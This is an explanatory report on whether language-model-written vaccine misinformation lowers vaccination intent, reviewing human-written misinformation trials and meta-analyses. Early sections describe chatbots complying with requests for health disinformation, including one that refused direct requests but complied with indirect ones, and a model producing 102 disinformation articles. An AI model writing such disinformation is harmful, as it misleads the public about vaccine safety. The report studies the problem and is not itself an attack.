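# Does vaccine misinformation written by language models lower people's intention to vaccinate?

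## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Vaccine misinformation consists of false or misleading claims about vaccines, such as the claim that they cause autism. Since about 2010, researchers have run experiments on whether reading such claims makes people less willing to vaccinate themselves or their children. People wrote nearly all the text in those experiments. Language models can now produce the same kind of text within seconds, and newer experiments measure how persuasive their writing is, though mostly on politics. It is still unclear whether misinformation written by a model lowers the intention to vaccinate, and whether it does so more than misinformation written by people.

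A large language model is a computer program trained on large amounts of text to write, translate or summarise. *New sources of inaccuracy*, an article on the errors of such models, explains that they compose by predicting a likely next word from statistical patterns in that text. A false paragraph can therefore be as fluent as a true one.

People first worried about vaccine misinformation from language models because the models made it cheaper to produce. Producing health content used to take expertise, labour and coordination, and Nan (2026), in *Generative AI and health misinformation*, points out that models supply text in an expert's style on demand and at scale. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) explains when this saves a campaign money. A campaign that uses a model pays very little for each draft, but it also pays a person to read the drafts and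 throw out the bad ones. If one draft in five is usable, that person reads five drafts for every post, so the model saves money as long as reading five drafts takes less time than writing one post. In *Health Disinformation Use Case Highlighting the Urgent Need for Artificial Intelligence Vigilance* (2024), health professionals and researchers with no special skill in getting round safeguards used one public model to generate 102 blog articles of disinformation about vaccines and vaping in 65 minutes. The articles were roughly 170 words each, and nobody tested them on readers.

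Not everyone agreed that this was a new danger. *Misinformation reloaded?*, a commentary that draws on communication studies, cognitive science and political science, calls fears about more plentiful, higher-quality and personalised misinformation overblown. Both sides can agree that models write false text cheaply, but they disagree about what happens once it is written.

### What counts as misinformation

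Misinformation means claims that are false or misleading by the best evidence available at the time, regardless of why people spread them. The time qualifier matters for a new vaccine because the evidence changes from month to month. *Endorsement of COVID-19 misinformation among criminal legal involved individuals*, a study from the pandemic, uses the same standard. Many authors reserve "disinformation" for deliberate falsehood. In *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement of the American Psychological Association, van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues (2025) prefer the broader word "misinformation" because motive is hard to prove.

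Misinformation can be hard to separate from accurate reporting, because a text can mislead even when each fact in it is correct. Van der Linden and colleagues give the example of an early 2021 *Chicago Tribune* headline about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination, and whose death a federal agency was investigating. They treat the headline as misleading because it implied that the vaccine had killed him, for which there was no evidence at the time. An accurate report of a rare side effect need not mislead, but it too may put readers off vaccination. "Vaccine-sceptical content" covers both, since it means any content that gives reasons to doubt a vaccine, whether or not its individual statements are false.

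### From text to harm

Several things have to happen before a model's text leads to a missed vaccination. The model has to comply with a request to write it, and people have to see it. Some of them have to believe it, their intention to vaccinate has to fall as a result, and they have to miss a vaccine they would otherwise have had. Researchers usually study one of these steps at a time.

In *Cross-Sectional Evaluation of Medical Disinformation Safeguards in Consumer-Facing Large Language Model Platforms*, Modi, Alex and colleagues (2026) studied the first step, whether chatbots write disinformation when asked. In late November 2025 they sent six chatbots 30 direct requests for health disinformation on six topics, one of which was the false link between vaccines and autism. Two reviewers counted a response as disinformation if it presented the false claim as fact, with no correction or disclaimer.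 ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini produced none. Copilot and Meta AI produced disinformation for 47% of the requests and Grok for 63%. These percentages are compliance rates, and they depend heavily on how the tester words the request. Gemini, which had refused every direct request, produced disinformation for 58 of 60 indirect ones. The study did not test the text on readers, so it does not show whether any of it would have changed their minds. *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes*, a review of the field, makes the same point about the 102 blog articles.

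The next term is reach, meaning how many people see a message and how often. However well a model writes an article, it does no harm if nobody reads it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that getting content in front of people often costs more than generating it, and that AI-generated items make up only around 1% of the content flagged as misleading on social media.

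Among people who see the text, the effect tends to weaken at each further step. According to van der Linden and colleagues, misinformation typically has very large effects on beliefs, considerably smaller ones on attitudes and small ones on intentions, while few studies have measured behaviour directly. *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions* (de Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues, 2022) also found little evidence on behaviour, because most research had looked at whether people believe false news or would share it. A parent may come to believe a false claim about side effects and still want the vaccine because the disease seems worse. Another may lose the intention to vaccinate for a week and then follow the doctor's advice. A result about one step, whether reassuring or alarming, therefore does not settle what happens at the next. For instance,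 one chatbot's refusal to write misinformation protects nobody if the person asking can get the text from another.

### How researchers ask about intent

Vaccination intent is how likely people say they are to accept a vaccine, for themselves or for a child. Uptake is whether people get vaccinated, according to records or their own later report. Experiments nearly always measure intent because doing so takes one question at the end of a survey, whereas measuring uptake takes months of waiting and access to records.

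Surveys measure intention to vaccinate in several ways. Some offer four answers, from "definitely" through two kinds of "unsure" to "definitely not". Others have participants rate their agreement with a statement such as "I intend to get this vaccine" on a 7-point scale, or give a number between 0 and 100. If researchers count only the people who answer "definitely", then someone who moves from "definitely" to "unsure, but leaning towards yes" counts as a loss, though that person may well still get vaccinated. A 0 to 100 scale detects smaller changes, but a drop from 90 to 85 may have no practical meaning. Some studies use a hypothetical vaccine. In one experiment that van der Linden and colleagues describe, participants said how likely they would be to immunise a fictitious child against an unfamiliar disease.

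*Two Truths and a Lie* (2021), a study of COVID-19 misinformation and the Alexa voice assistant, cautions that a person who does not intend to get a vaccine has not necessarily ruled out ever getting one. The survey also had no question about how soon those who did intend to get one would do so.

Suppose 2,000 adults join an experiment, and 1,000 of them are randomly assigned to read a false article about a vaccine while the other 1,000 read nothing. Afterwards, 48% of those who read the article say they will "definitely" accept the vaccine, compared with 54% of those who read nothing. Researchers could report this as a difference of 6 percentage points, which is 54% minus 48%. They could also say that the article cut firm acceptance by about 11%, because 6 is about 11% of 54. Both descriptions are correct, but the second makes the effect sound much worse.

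Another 2,000 people would have given slightly different figures by chance alone. Researchers therefore report a range called a 95% confidence interval. If the experiment were repeated many times, about 95 in 100 of these ranges would contain the true difference. In the example, the range runs from a fall of 1.6 points to a fall of 10.4. With only 200 people in each group, the same percentages would give a range from a fall of about 16 points to a rise of about 4. Because that range includes zero, researchers would report "no significant effect", even though the data would also be consistent with a large fall.

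When a study reports average answers on a scale, percentage points do not work, so researchers often use Cohen's d. This is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual answers spread. If the people who read nothing average 70 out of 100, the readers of the false article average 65 and the standard deviation is 25, then d is 5 divided by 25, or 0.2. A gap of 0.4 on a 7-point scale with a standard deviation of 2 also gives 0.2, so researchers can compare studies that asked the question differently. They usually call 0.2 small, meaning that the gap is small relative to the spread of answers, but d does not measure how many vaccination appointments people will miss.

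### Lower than what?

An experiment measures a persuasive effect relative to its control condition, which is whatever the comparison group sees. Suppose a language model wrote the false article in the example, and the experiment has two more groups of 1,000. One reads an accurate article about the vaccine, and the other reads a false article that a person wrote. The same 48% can now be compared with three different figures.

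| What the comparison group read | Comparison group answering "definitely" | Result for the model's false article (48%) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 6 points lower | 1.6 to 10.4 points lower |
| An accurate article | 57% | 9 points lower | 4.6 to 13.4 points lower |
| A false article that a person wrote | 49% | 1 point lower | 5.4 points lower to 3.4 points higher |

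Comparing the model's false article with no article measures the whole effect of reading it. Comparing it with an accurate article gives a larger difference, 9 points, but 3 of those points come from the accurate article raising intent. The second comparison suits a reader who sees the false article when they might otherwise have seen a health service's page. Only a comparison with a false article written by a person shows whether it matters that a model did the writing. In the example, that difference is too small for the experiment to distinguish from zero.

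Real studies produce this pattern too. Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, compared articles by GPT-3, an early large language model, with genuine covert propaganda from foreign campaigns. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists the effects on readers' agreement as 21.2 percentage points for the model's text and 23 for the human propaganda. The model's articles were no more persuasive than what propagandists could already write, but a reader who saw only the 21.2 figure could mistake them for a serious new capability. The subject was politics, and GPT-3 is long out of date, so we can infer little from these figures about vaccines or current models.

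### What a model adds

Uplift is the harm a person can do with a model beyond what the same person could do without it. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) define it as the increase over what conventional tools already allow, so they want every study to include people who work without AI but with a search engine and other ordinary resources. Without that group, researchers would attribute to the model everything its user could have done anyway. Others use the word inconsistently. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) found that RAND, a research institute, applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, while the UK's AI safety institute ties it to harmful tasks and OpenAI has used it for the difference between one model version and the next. A claim of "uplift" is therefore hard to interpret unless its author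 states the baseline.

For misinformation, uplift can arise even if each message is no more persuasive than before, because a model may let the same people publish more for the same money. *Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) documents such a case at DC Weekly, a website that posed as an American news outlet and belonged to a Russian influence operation. In September 2023 its operators started using a model to rewrite articles from other sites. Daily output reached 2.4 times that of the site's busier period before the change, and in a survey experiment the new articles persuaded about as well as the old ones. Wack and colleagues cannot rule out that something else in the operation changed at the same time. The 2.4 figure is also for articles published, and readership may not have grown.

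Before the site's operators adopted a model, they wrote hardly anything and copied other outlets' stories almost word for word. Someone who wants to spread vaccine misinformation can do the same today with false articles already online, at almost no cost. Comparing the cost of a model with that of a paid writer therefore probably overstates what the model saves, at least for a campaign that does not need original text.

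This report starts with randomised trials of vaccine misinformation written by people, since they are the most direct evidence on intent. Pooled results show how typical any single trial is and how often a change in intent leads to a change in vaccination. Data from Facebook, vaccination records and surveys help show how many people misinformation reaches, which the trials don't measure. The report then covers experiments with model-written text, followed by experiments in which people converse with a model. Finally, it draws on both bodies of work to judge how far results on human-written misinformation apply to models, what developers' tests before release measure, and how to design a trial that would directly measure uplift for vaccine misinformation.

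## Randomised trials of vaccine misinformation written by people

### A fictitious child and an invented disease

Jolley and Douglas (2014) ran one of the first trials of this kind in *The Effects of Anti-Vaccine Conspiracy Theories on Vaccination Intentions*. They had already surveyed 89 British parents and found that those who believed more strongly in conspiracy theories about vaccines were less willing to vaccinate. This link could arise because such beliefs lower people's willingness, or because people who already distrust vaccines find the theories convincing. An experiment can distinguish between these explanations by randomly assigning who reads the theory.

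In April 2013, researchers recruited 246 Americans online and randomly divided them into three groups. One group read an article that falsely claimed the vaccine industry hides evidence of harm to protect its profits. Another read an article refuting such claims, and the third read nothing. All participants then imagined that they had an eight-month-old baby, Sophie, and that a doctor had told them about a vaccine against "dysomeria", a made-up disease. They rated how likely they were to vaccinate her on a scale from 1 to 7.

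Average intent to vaccinate was 4.87 among people who had read the false article, 5.47 among those who had read nothing, and 5.69 among those who had read the refutation. The false article therefore lowered intent by 0.60 points compared with no article (Cohen's d = 0.37), or by 0.82 points compared with the refutation (d = 0.53). Using the refutation group as the comparison makes d more than 40% larger, although the false article and its readers are the same.

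Both figures are also imprecise, because each group ended up with only 60 to 66 people. The 95% confidence interval around the 0.60-point fall runs from about 0.1 to 1.1 points. Jolley and Douglas also excluded people who failed an attention check or spent less than 30 seconds on the article. This removed 30% of the people assigned to the false article but only 16% of those assigned to read nothing, who had no article to skim. The analysis therefore left out people who glanced at the false article and dismissed it, but kept similar people in the no-article group. As a result, it describes attentive readers and may overstate the effect on everyone who received the article.

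Readers of the false article also rated vaccines as more dangerous, which best explained their lower intention to vaccinate. They may have been easy to persuade because dysomeria is a fictitious disease, so they had no prior opinion about it.

### Five posts and a factual comparison group

In *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent*, Loomba, de Figueiredo and colleagues (2021) surveyed 8,001 people in the UK and the US in September 2020, some months before regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines. Participants said whether they would accept a COVID-19 vaccine. Some then saw five social media posts containing misinformation that had recently circulated, while the others saw factual information about the vaccines. Everyone then answered the question again.

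In the UK, the share of people who would "definitely" accept a vaccine was 6.2 percentage points lower after misinformation than after factual information (95% interval 3.9 to 8.5). In the US, it was 6.4 points lower (95% interval 4.0 to 8.8). People's answers before and after seeing the posts show that the UK figure is close to the share whom the misinformation put off, but the US figure is not.

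| | UK | US |
|---|---|---|
| "Definitely" before seeing anything | 54.1% | 42.5% |
| "Definitely" after misinformation | 48.6% | 39.8% |
| "Definitely" after factual information | 54.8% | 46.3% |
| Change after misinformation | down 5.5 points | down 2.7 points |
| Change after factual information | up 0.7 points | up 3.8 points |

The gap was almost the same size in both countries, but the fall in willingness after misinformation was twice as large in the UK, where it accounts for almost the whole gap. In the US, willingness in the misinformation group fell by only 2.7 points. The other 3.8 points, nearly 60% of the gap, come from people who became more willing after seeing accurate information. (The rounded US figures add up to 6.5 points, slightly more than the 6.4 that Loomba and colleagues report.)

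Neither country had a group that saw nothing, so these changes don't isolate the effect of the information either. Some people answer differently the second time because a survey has made them think about the question. If Americans would have become slightly more willing anyway, the misinformation lowered willingness by more than 2.7 points, and the accurate information raised it by less than 3.8.

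*Effect of information provision on parental intention toward COVID-19 vaccination for children* reports an experiment with 359,110 parents in South Korea, in which information about the vaccine raised the intention to vaccinate by about 1.6 points compared with no information. Showing a control group accurate information can therefore raise its intent, which makes the measured effect of false posts larger. If false posts add to what people already see instead of replacing accurate information, the 6.4-point figure for the US is probably too high.

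### One false headline

*Quantifying the Effects of Fake News on Behavior* (Greene and Murphy, 2021) tested the effect of a single exposure to a false story in 3,746 people. One of the researchers writes in The Conversation that they recruited people through an Irish news site in May 2020 and showed each of them four true stories about the pandemic and two false ones drawn from a set of four. Two of the false stories were about food that supposedly helps against the virus. Another claimed that drug companies were hiding the side effects of a vaccine then in development. The last linked Ireland's forthcoming contact-tracing app to people from Cambridge Analytica, a political data firm. According to *Debriefing works*, a follow-up to the experiment, participants did not know at the start that it was about misinformation.

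People who read the story about the app were 5% less willing to download it than people who had not read it. The vaccine story produced no significant change in the intention to get vaccinated. However, everyone read two of the four false stories, so the comparison group for the vaccine story had also read misinformation. If the story about the app made people warier of health authorities in general, it may have slightly lowered the comparison group's intention to get vaccinated, and the measured effect of the vaccine story would then be too small.

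Greene and Murphy then ran three more experiments with two colleagues in June and July 2021, when COVID-19 vaccines were available in many countries. In the first, de Saint Laurent and colleagues recruited 1,269 unvaccinated people, with an average age of 28, from six mainly English-speaking countries. A third saw one false headline against the vaccines and two true, neutral ones. Another third saw a false headline in favour of the vaccines and two neutral ones, and the rest saw three neutral headlines. The researchers had tested the false headlines on 239 other people and kept those that seemed most likely to affect intentions.

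Participants then rated the statement "I intend to get a COVID-19 vaccine" from 1 to 7. They averaged 4.99 after the false headline against vaccines, 4.96 after neutral headlines and 5.01 after the false headline in favour. Many participants' ratings had little room to change, because those who had earlier told the recruitment website that they opposed the vaccines averaged below 2, and those who supported them averaged above 6.5. But ratings also barely differed among people with neutral opinions, who averaged 4.40 after the false headline and 4.37 after the neutral ones.

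The second experiment tested whether true headlines would affect intent to vaccinate more than false ones. De Saint Laurent and colleagues showed 646 new participants an accurate headline that was either favourable or unfavourable to the vaccines, for instance about rare blood clots, and compared them with people from the first experiment. The unfavourable headlines did not lower intent, so accurate vaccine-sceptical content had no more effect than false content. People who saw favourable headlines were slightly less willing to vaccinate (4.67) than those who saw neutral ones (4.77), perhaps because any news about the vaccines reminded them of side effects. This comparison is weaker than the others because the researchers recruited the new participants separately and did not randomly assign people between the two experiments.

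In the third experiment, 1,548 people saw the headlines either once or twice, about three days apart. People tend to find a claim more believable when they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect, and this effect appeared here too. On a 5-point accuracy scale, people rated the false anti-vaccine headlines 2.18 after seeing them once and 2.56 after seeing them twice (d = 0.33). Even the higher rating is below 3, the answer for "I don't know", so most people still did not believe the headlines.

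Participants' intention to get vaccinated did not fall after they saw a false headline against vaccines. After adjustment for earlier opinions, it was slightly higher among them (4.75) than among people who had seen neutral headlines (4.51). De Saint Laurent and colleagues describe only the rise after false headlines in favour of vaccines as statistically significant, but the test result they give matches their figures for the headlines against vaccines. They suggest that a mention of vaccines may have reminded people to get one, or that the claims made some readers more critical of the anti-vaccine case. They also calculated how well the evidence fits no effect, and it fits moderately well, so the rise may be due to chance.

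Across all the false headlines in this experiment, there was practically no correlation between how accurate people thought a headline was and whether they intended to get vaccinated.

### Trials since the pandemic began to fade

In *Fighting fire with fire*, Biddlestone, Green and colleagues (2025) came close to repeating the 2014 experiment, but with a real disease. In January 2022 they recruited 720 American Reddit users. Of these, 152 read an article adapted from Jolley and Douglas's text to make false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and another 152 read nothing. The other participants read a text about governments that spread such claims on purpose, either alone or with the false article. Everyone then said how likely they were to accept an effective vaccine against a new variant.

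Intent did not differ significantly between the groups, and the article did not even raise belief in the conspiracy theories it described. These participants were hard to influence. On a scale from 1 to 7, their belief in conspiracy theories about COVID-19 vaccines averaged 1.50, and their intention to accept the vaccine averaged 6.04. In the 2014 trial, people who read nothing averaged 3.56 on a similar belief scale. Biddlestone and colleagues think that opinions had become entrenched after two years of the pandemic. They also point to an earlier experiment in which conspiracy theories about health raised belief when researchers had invented them, but not when they were already in circulation. Their own trial could reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.4 or larger, which is large for this research, so it could have missed a small fall in intent.

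Another group of researchers avoided entrenched opinions by inventing a virus, "COVID-66". They recruited 332 people in the UK, with equal numbers for, against and neutral towards COVID-19 vaccines. Half saw five social media posts making false claims about a COVID-66 vaccine, and the other half saw no posts. The researchers modelled the claims on ones that fact-checkers had rejected during the real pandemic. Before and after, participants estimated their chance of getting vaccinated by choosing one of ten bands, from 0–10% to 90–100%.

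The average answer in the group that saw the posts fell from 6.24 to 5.93 on this ten-step scale, while the other group's barely changed, from 6.08 to 6.02. The difference between the two changes is a quarter of a step, or about 2.5 percentage points in the stated chance of getting vaccinated. The researchers report it as d = 0.24, which makes the effect look larger than it is because they divided by the spread in how much people changed their answers, and that spread is far smaller than the spread in their initial willingness. Dividing by the spread of the answers themselves, as in the other trials, gives a d of only about 0.07.

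Participants in this trial also estimated how many others in the experiment would choose to get vaccinated, before giving their own intention. The posts lowered this estimate relative to the group that saw no posts, and the researchers attribute about 40% of the fall in intent to this difference. Some people may have become less willing partly because they thought others would refuse, even if the claims did not fully convince them. The evidence for this is thin, because the confidence interval for the indirect effect only just excludes zero, and more than half of the difference in estimates arose because the group that saw no posts became more optimistic about others. Asking about others immediately before asking about one's own intention may also have made the link stronger than it would be in daily life.

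### Why the results differ

The trials disagree less than a count of significant and non-significant results would suggest. If willingness follows a bell curve and people answer "definitely" above a certain point on it, the result of Loomba and colleagues can be put on the same scale as the others. The gap between misinformation and factual information is then about d = 0.16 in the UK and 0.17 in the US. The fall from each country's starting point after misinformation is about 0.14 in the UK and 0.07 in the US.

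| Trial | Date | False content | Comparison | Change in intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jolley and Douglas | 2013 | One article | Nothing | Lower, d = 0.37 |
| Greene and Murphy | May 2020 | One vaccine story | Other false stories | No significant change |
| Loomba and colleagues | September 2020 | Five posts | Factual information | Lower, d of about 0.16 |
| de Saint Laurent and colleagues, first experiment | June 2021 | One headline | Neutral headlines | No significant change, d = 0.01 higher |
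| de Saint Laurent and colleagues, third experiment | June–July 2021 | One headline, once or twice | Neutral headlines | Slightly higher, d of about 0.1 |
| Biddlestone and colleagues | January 2022 | One article | Nothing | No significant change |
| Invented virus | Published 2025 | Five posts | Nothing | Lower, d of about 0.07 |

The largest effect comes from the smallest trial, which also had the most dropout among readers of its false article. The "no effect" results in the other trials are still compatible with a small fall. In the first experiment by de Saint Laurent and colleagues, the confidence interval runs from a fall of about d = 0.12 to a rise of about 0.15, which includes a fall as small as the one in the US in September 2020. This interval and the slight rise in their third experiment are good evidence against a substantial effect of one headline.

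The number of messages probably accounts for much of the difference. Both trials with five posts found a fall in intent, and none of the trials with a single headline did. Showing people one headline twice doesn't test this explanation well, because the repeat adds familiarity but no new reason to refuse a vaccine. If the effects of different posts simply add up, each of the five British posts lowered firm acceptance by about 1 point, and each of the American ones by about half a point. To detect even the British effect reliably, a trial of one post would need roughly 20,000 people in each group, far more than any of the headline trials had. None of the trials varied how many different false claims people read, so nobody knows whether the effects add up or the first claim causes most of the fall in intent.

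A single false story about other subjects may also have little effect. In *Evaluating real-world effects of one-off fake news exposure* (2025), a false story about a food did not significantly change how much of it people ate. A false story about climate change reduced signatures on a petition but did not affect two other kinds of behaviour.

The control condition explains much of the American result but little of the British one, where people who read factual information hardly changed. It can't explain the fall in the invented-virus trial, because the comparison group there saw nothing.

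De Saint Laurent and colleagues give two other reasons to doubt the size of the effect in Loomba's trial. Nobody could get a COVID-19 vaccine in September 2020, so participants were making a hypothetical choice, and they might have chosen differently once they had accurate information about a specific vaccine. Greene and Murphy's trial took place even earlier, and its false story about a vaccine had no significant effect, so asking about an unavailable vaccine is not enough to produce a fall in intention to vaccinate. Still, all three trials that found a fall asked about a vaccine that participants could not get, and two of those vaccines were for diseases that do not exist. The trials in which people could get the vaccine found no fall. This pattern is consistent with misinformation having more influence while people are still forming an opinion, and it gives reason to doubt that the 6-point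 figure applies to established vaccines.

De Saint Laurent and colleagues also criticise the questions that participants answered after each post. Loomba and colleagues asked whether the post made them less inclined to get vaccinated, whether they agreed with it and trusted it, and whether they would check or share it. Answering such questions five times could suggest to people that the posts ought to change their minds. De Saint Laurent and colleagues partly tested this in their third experiment, where participants rated the accuracy of each headline and intent still did not fall. But they left out the most suggestive question, about feeling less inclined to get vaccinated, so its influence remains unknown. The invented-virus trial found a small fall in intent with posts that people saw between two surveys, which suggests that the effect does not depend entirely on questions of this kind.

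People's earlier opinions mattered far more than what they read in these trials. In the third experiment by de Saint Laurent and colleagues, earlier opinion accounted for more than half of the variation in intent, and the type of headline for about 0.5%. Béchard and colleagues (2024), in *The Resilience of Attitude Toward Vaccination*, likewise found that general attitude to vaccination was the main influence on how 525 Canadians judged an article containing misinformation about COVID-19 vaccines. But they asked about that attitude only after people had read the article, and every participant read some version of it, so the trial can't show how much effect the misinformation itself had.

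Samples with many firm supporters and opponents will tend to show small average effects, even if undecided people change a lot. Undecided people have the most room to change, but the trials provide little evidence about them. The first experiment by de Saint Laurent and colleagues had only about 140 neutral people in each group, so the false headline could have lowered their intention to vaccinate by 0.3 points on the 7-point scale without being detected.

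## Pooled results and the step from intention to vaccination

### Effects on belief

A meta-analysis averages the results of many trials, giving more weight to the more precise ones. Schmid and Bauer (2026), in *Impact of Exposure to Health Misinformation on Belief in Health Misinformation*, combined 31 results from 14 studies with 18,115 people. Their meta-analysis covers health misinformation in general and measures belief in the false claims, not intention to vaccinate. Compared with neutral control groups, misinformation raised false belief by an average Hedges' g of 0.24 (95% interval 0.10 to 0.38). Hedges' g is Cohen's d with a slight correction for small samples.

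An effect of 0.24 means there is about a 57% chance that a randomly chosen person who has seen the misinformation will hold the false belief more strongly than a randomly chosen person who has not. If misinformation had no effect, the chance would be 50%.

Longer texts had an average effect of 0.41 (95% interval 0.27 to 0.55), while shorter statements had almost none, at 0.06 (95% interval −0.08 to 0.20). This fits the individual trials, in which one article had the largest effect on intent and single headlines had no clear effect. Studies with longer texts may also have differed in their topics or participants, so length may not be the cause. If it is, the speed at which language models write matters more for articles than for headlines, which a person can also write quickly.

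The effect also varied widely between studies (heterogeneity). If every study had measured the same effect, 18,115 people would have been enough to estimate it to within about 0.03 either way, but the interval Schmid and Bauer report is nearly five times as wide. A rough calculation that weights all 14 studies equally puts the true effect between about −0.3 in some settings and about 0.75 in others. Text length explains only part of this variation, because the intervals for longer and shorter texts are also much wider than chance alone would make them. The average of 0.24 therefore doesn't reliably predict the effect of any particular false article.

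These figures are hard to reconcile with the view of van der Linden and colleagues that misinformation typically has very large effects on beliefs. Their consensus statement relies partly on laboratory experiments, which often use invented events that participants know only from what the researchers tell them. People judge a false claim about a familiar vaccine against what they already think, so the smaller figures are probably the better guide for vaccines in use.

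### Effects on intention

Schmid, Altay and Scherer (2023), in *The Psychological Impacts and Message Features of Health Misinformation*, looked at intentions as well as beliefs. They searched three databases in May 2022 and found 64 randomised trials with 37,552 participants, on topics including vaccines, food, tobacco and climate change. They left out trials that compared misinformation only with accurate information or a correction, which excludes the trial by Loomba and colleagues.

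They counted how often a comparison between misinformation and a neutral control condition gave a statistically significant result, rather than averaging the sizes of the effects. "Mixed" in the table means that some measures of an outcome changed and others did not, and "reversed" means that misinformation had the opposite of the expected effect.

| Outcome | Comparisons | Harmful effect | Mixed | No effect | Reversed |
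|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and belief | 53 | 23 (43%) | 9 | 20 | 1 |
| Attitudes | 40 | 12 (30%) | 15 | 11 | 2 |
| Intentions | 31 | 7 (23%) | 6 | 15 | 3 |

In one of the trials that found a harmful effect on intentions, young Chinese adults became less willing to get the vaccine against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. In one of the trials that found the opposite effect, German healthcare workers became more likely to recommend some COVID-19 vaccines after reading misinformation against vaccination.

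Van der Linden and colleagues cite this review for the finding that misinformation did harm in 49% of cases. That figure includes every comparison in which any psychological outcome, such as knowledge, attitudes or trust, got worse. For intentions alone, the share is less than half as large.

None of the 64 trials directly measured a health behaviour such as getting vaccinated. Only one trial of vaccine misinformation recorded any behaviour. It measured whether participants wrote a comment in response, and the misinformation made no difference.

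Van der Linden and colleagues base their judgement that the average effect on intentions is small on individual studies, including some of the trials in the previous section, rather than on a calculated average. The counts in the table are compatible with their judgement but can't confirm it, because most of the comparisons involved fewer than 620 people. Schmid, Altay and Scherer calculate that a trial needs about that many to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d = 0.2. If misinformation lowered intention by d = 0.1 in every trial, and each trial had 620 participants, only about 24% of the trials would find a significant fall, which is close to the 7 out of 31 (23%) that did. The 15 results of "no effect" are therefore weak evidence that misinformation leaves intentions unchanged.

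A small harmful effect that was the same everywhere would almost never produce a significant rise in intention, so it doesn't explain the three reversed results. More likely, the effect on intention varies between settings, as the effect on belief does.

Journals may also be less willing to publish trials that show no effect, and Schmid, Altay and Scherer could not rule this out. This bias inflates the published results of small trials the most. With 100 people in each group, a difference has to reach about d = 0.28 to be significant. If the true effect were 0.1 and journals published only significant falls, the published trials would average about 0.34. The 2014 trial by Jolley and Douglas was smaller still, so a difference had to reach about 0.35 to be significant, and they found 0.37. The effect may well be real, but small trials that only just reach significance tend to overestimate effects.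 But journals did publish 15 comparisons with no effect on intentions, so the bias can't be extreme.

An average effect also doesn't show whose intentions changed. A fall of d = 0.1 could mean that everyone becomes slightly less willing to vaccinate, or that nine people in ten stay the same and the tenth becomes much less willing. Both patterns could prevent a similar number of vaccinations, but in the second, an outbreak becomes more likely if the affected people live close together. Of the 40 comparisons in which Schmid, Altay and Scherer found harm, 10 showed it only in some participants or conditions. For example, Donald Trump's tweets against vaccination changed attitudes only among people who had voted for him. Such findings need caution, because testing many subgroups will produce some effects by chance, and many of the papers did not explain how they guarded against this. Most of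 the trials also took place online with American adults, so they provide little evidence about other countries.

### From intention to behaviour

People who intend to do something are more likely to do it. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, put the average correlation between intention and later behaviour at 0.42 across 465 studies. However, as *The Intention-Behavior Gap* explains, a correlation does not show how much changing an intention would change behaviour. Someone who gets a flu vaccine every autumn intends to get one and does so, but habit may account for both.

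Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments that assigned people to groups at random, made intentions significantly stronger in one group than in the other, and then measured what people did. On average, the groups differed by d = 0.66 in intentions and d = 0.36 in behaviour, so the effect on behaviour was slightly more than half the effect on intentions.

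Conner and Norman describe two later meta-analyses with the same design. In 11 experiments on physical activity, a change in intention of 0.45 led to a change in behaviour of 0.15, a third as much. In 25 experiments on exercise or healthy eating, a change in intention of 0.64 led to a change in behaviour of 0.41, nearly two thirds as much.

Even a third may be too high, because the programmes in these experiments could also change behaviour in other ways, for instance by making people more confident that they could act. Webb and Sheeran found 15 further experiments in which intentions hardly changed (d = 0.07) but behaviour still changed by 0.20. The 47 successful experiments changed intentions by 0.59 more than these did, and behaviour by 0.16 more. By that measure, only about 27% of a change in intention carries over to behaviour. However, selecting experiments with a significant change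 in intention favours those in which chance exaggerated that change, which makes the share that carries over look too small.

The effect on vaccination also depends on how long the change in intention lasts. In one study that Conner and Norman describe, intention correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions were stable, but at only 0.27 among people whose intentions fluctuated. Most trials of vaccine misinformation measure intention within minutes of exposure. If someone's doubts fade after a week and their appointment is a month away, the fall in intention will probably not affect whether they get vaccinated.

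All of these experiments tried to strengthen intentions, whereas misinformation weakens them, and losses and gains in intention may not affect vaccination equally. An adult who wants a flu vaccine still has to find a clinic and the time to go, but missing the vaccine takes no effort, so a loss of intention may affect vaccination more than an equal gain would. The opposite may be true for childhood vaccines. If a clinic offers them at routine visits or a school requires them, parents have to actively refuse, and mild doubt may not be enough to make them do so.

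### Opinion, access and reminders

Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2017), in *Increasing Vaccination*, reviewed research on what raises uptake where vaccines are available and affordable. Many studies have found that people who worry about a vaccine's safety are less likely to get it. But few randomised trials changed what people think or feel about vaccines, and those that did hardly raised uptake. In a trial from 1965, frightening messages made people more willing to get a tetanus vaccination but did not increase the number who got one. In a trial published in 2013, a video and written information gave parents with low confidence in vaccines a more positive view of them, but uptake did not rise. A later trial of a chatbot about the HPV vaccine also found no change in uptake.

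Five studies cited by Brewer and colleagues are exceptions. They changed how people saw the risk of tetanus or flu, and raised vaccination by an average of d = 0.33.

Programmes that act directly on behaviour had the most success. Some send reminders, make it easier to get to a clinic or treat vaccination as the default, for example by booking an appointment that stands unless the patient cancels it. Others offer incentives or make vaccination a condition of attending school. Most of these methods leave opinions unchanged and help willing people get vaccinated. *Increasing Vaccination Uptake*, a shorter guide for practitioners, presents the same model.

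Doctors' recommendations are also strongly associated with uptake. In one American study, 38% of adolescent boys whose parents had received a recommendation for the HPV vaccine were vaccinated, compared with 2% of the others. Parents who favour vaccines may choose doctors who recommend them, which could explain part of this gap. Still, many people talk to a doctor after reading a false article and before deciding about a vaccine, and that conversation may reduce the article's effect.

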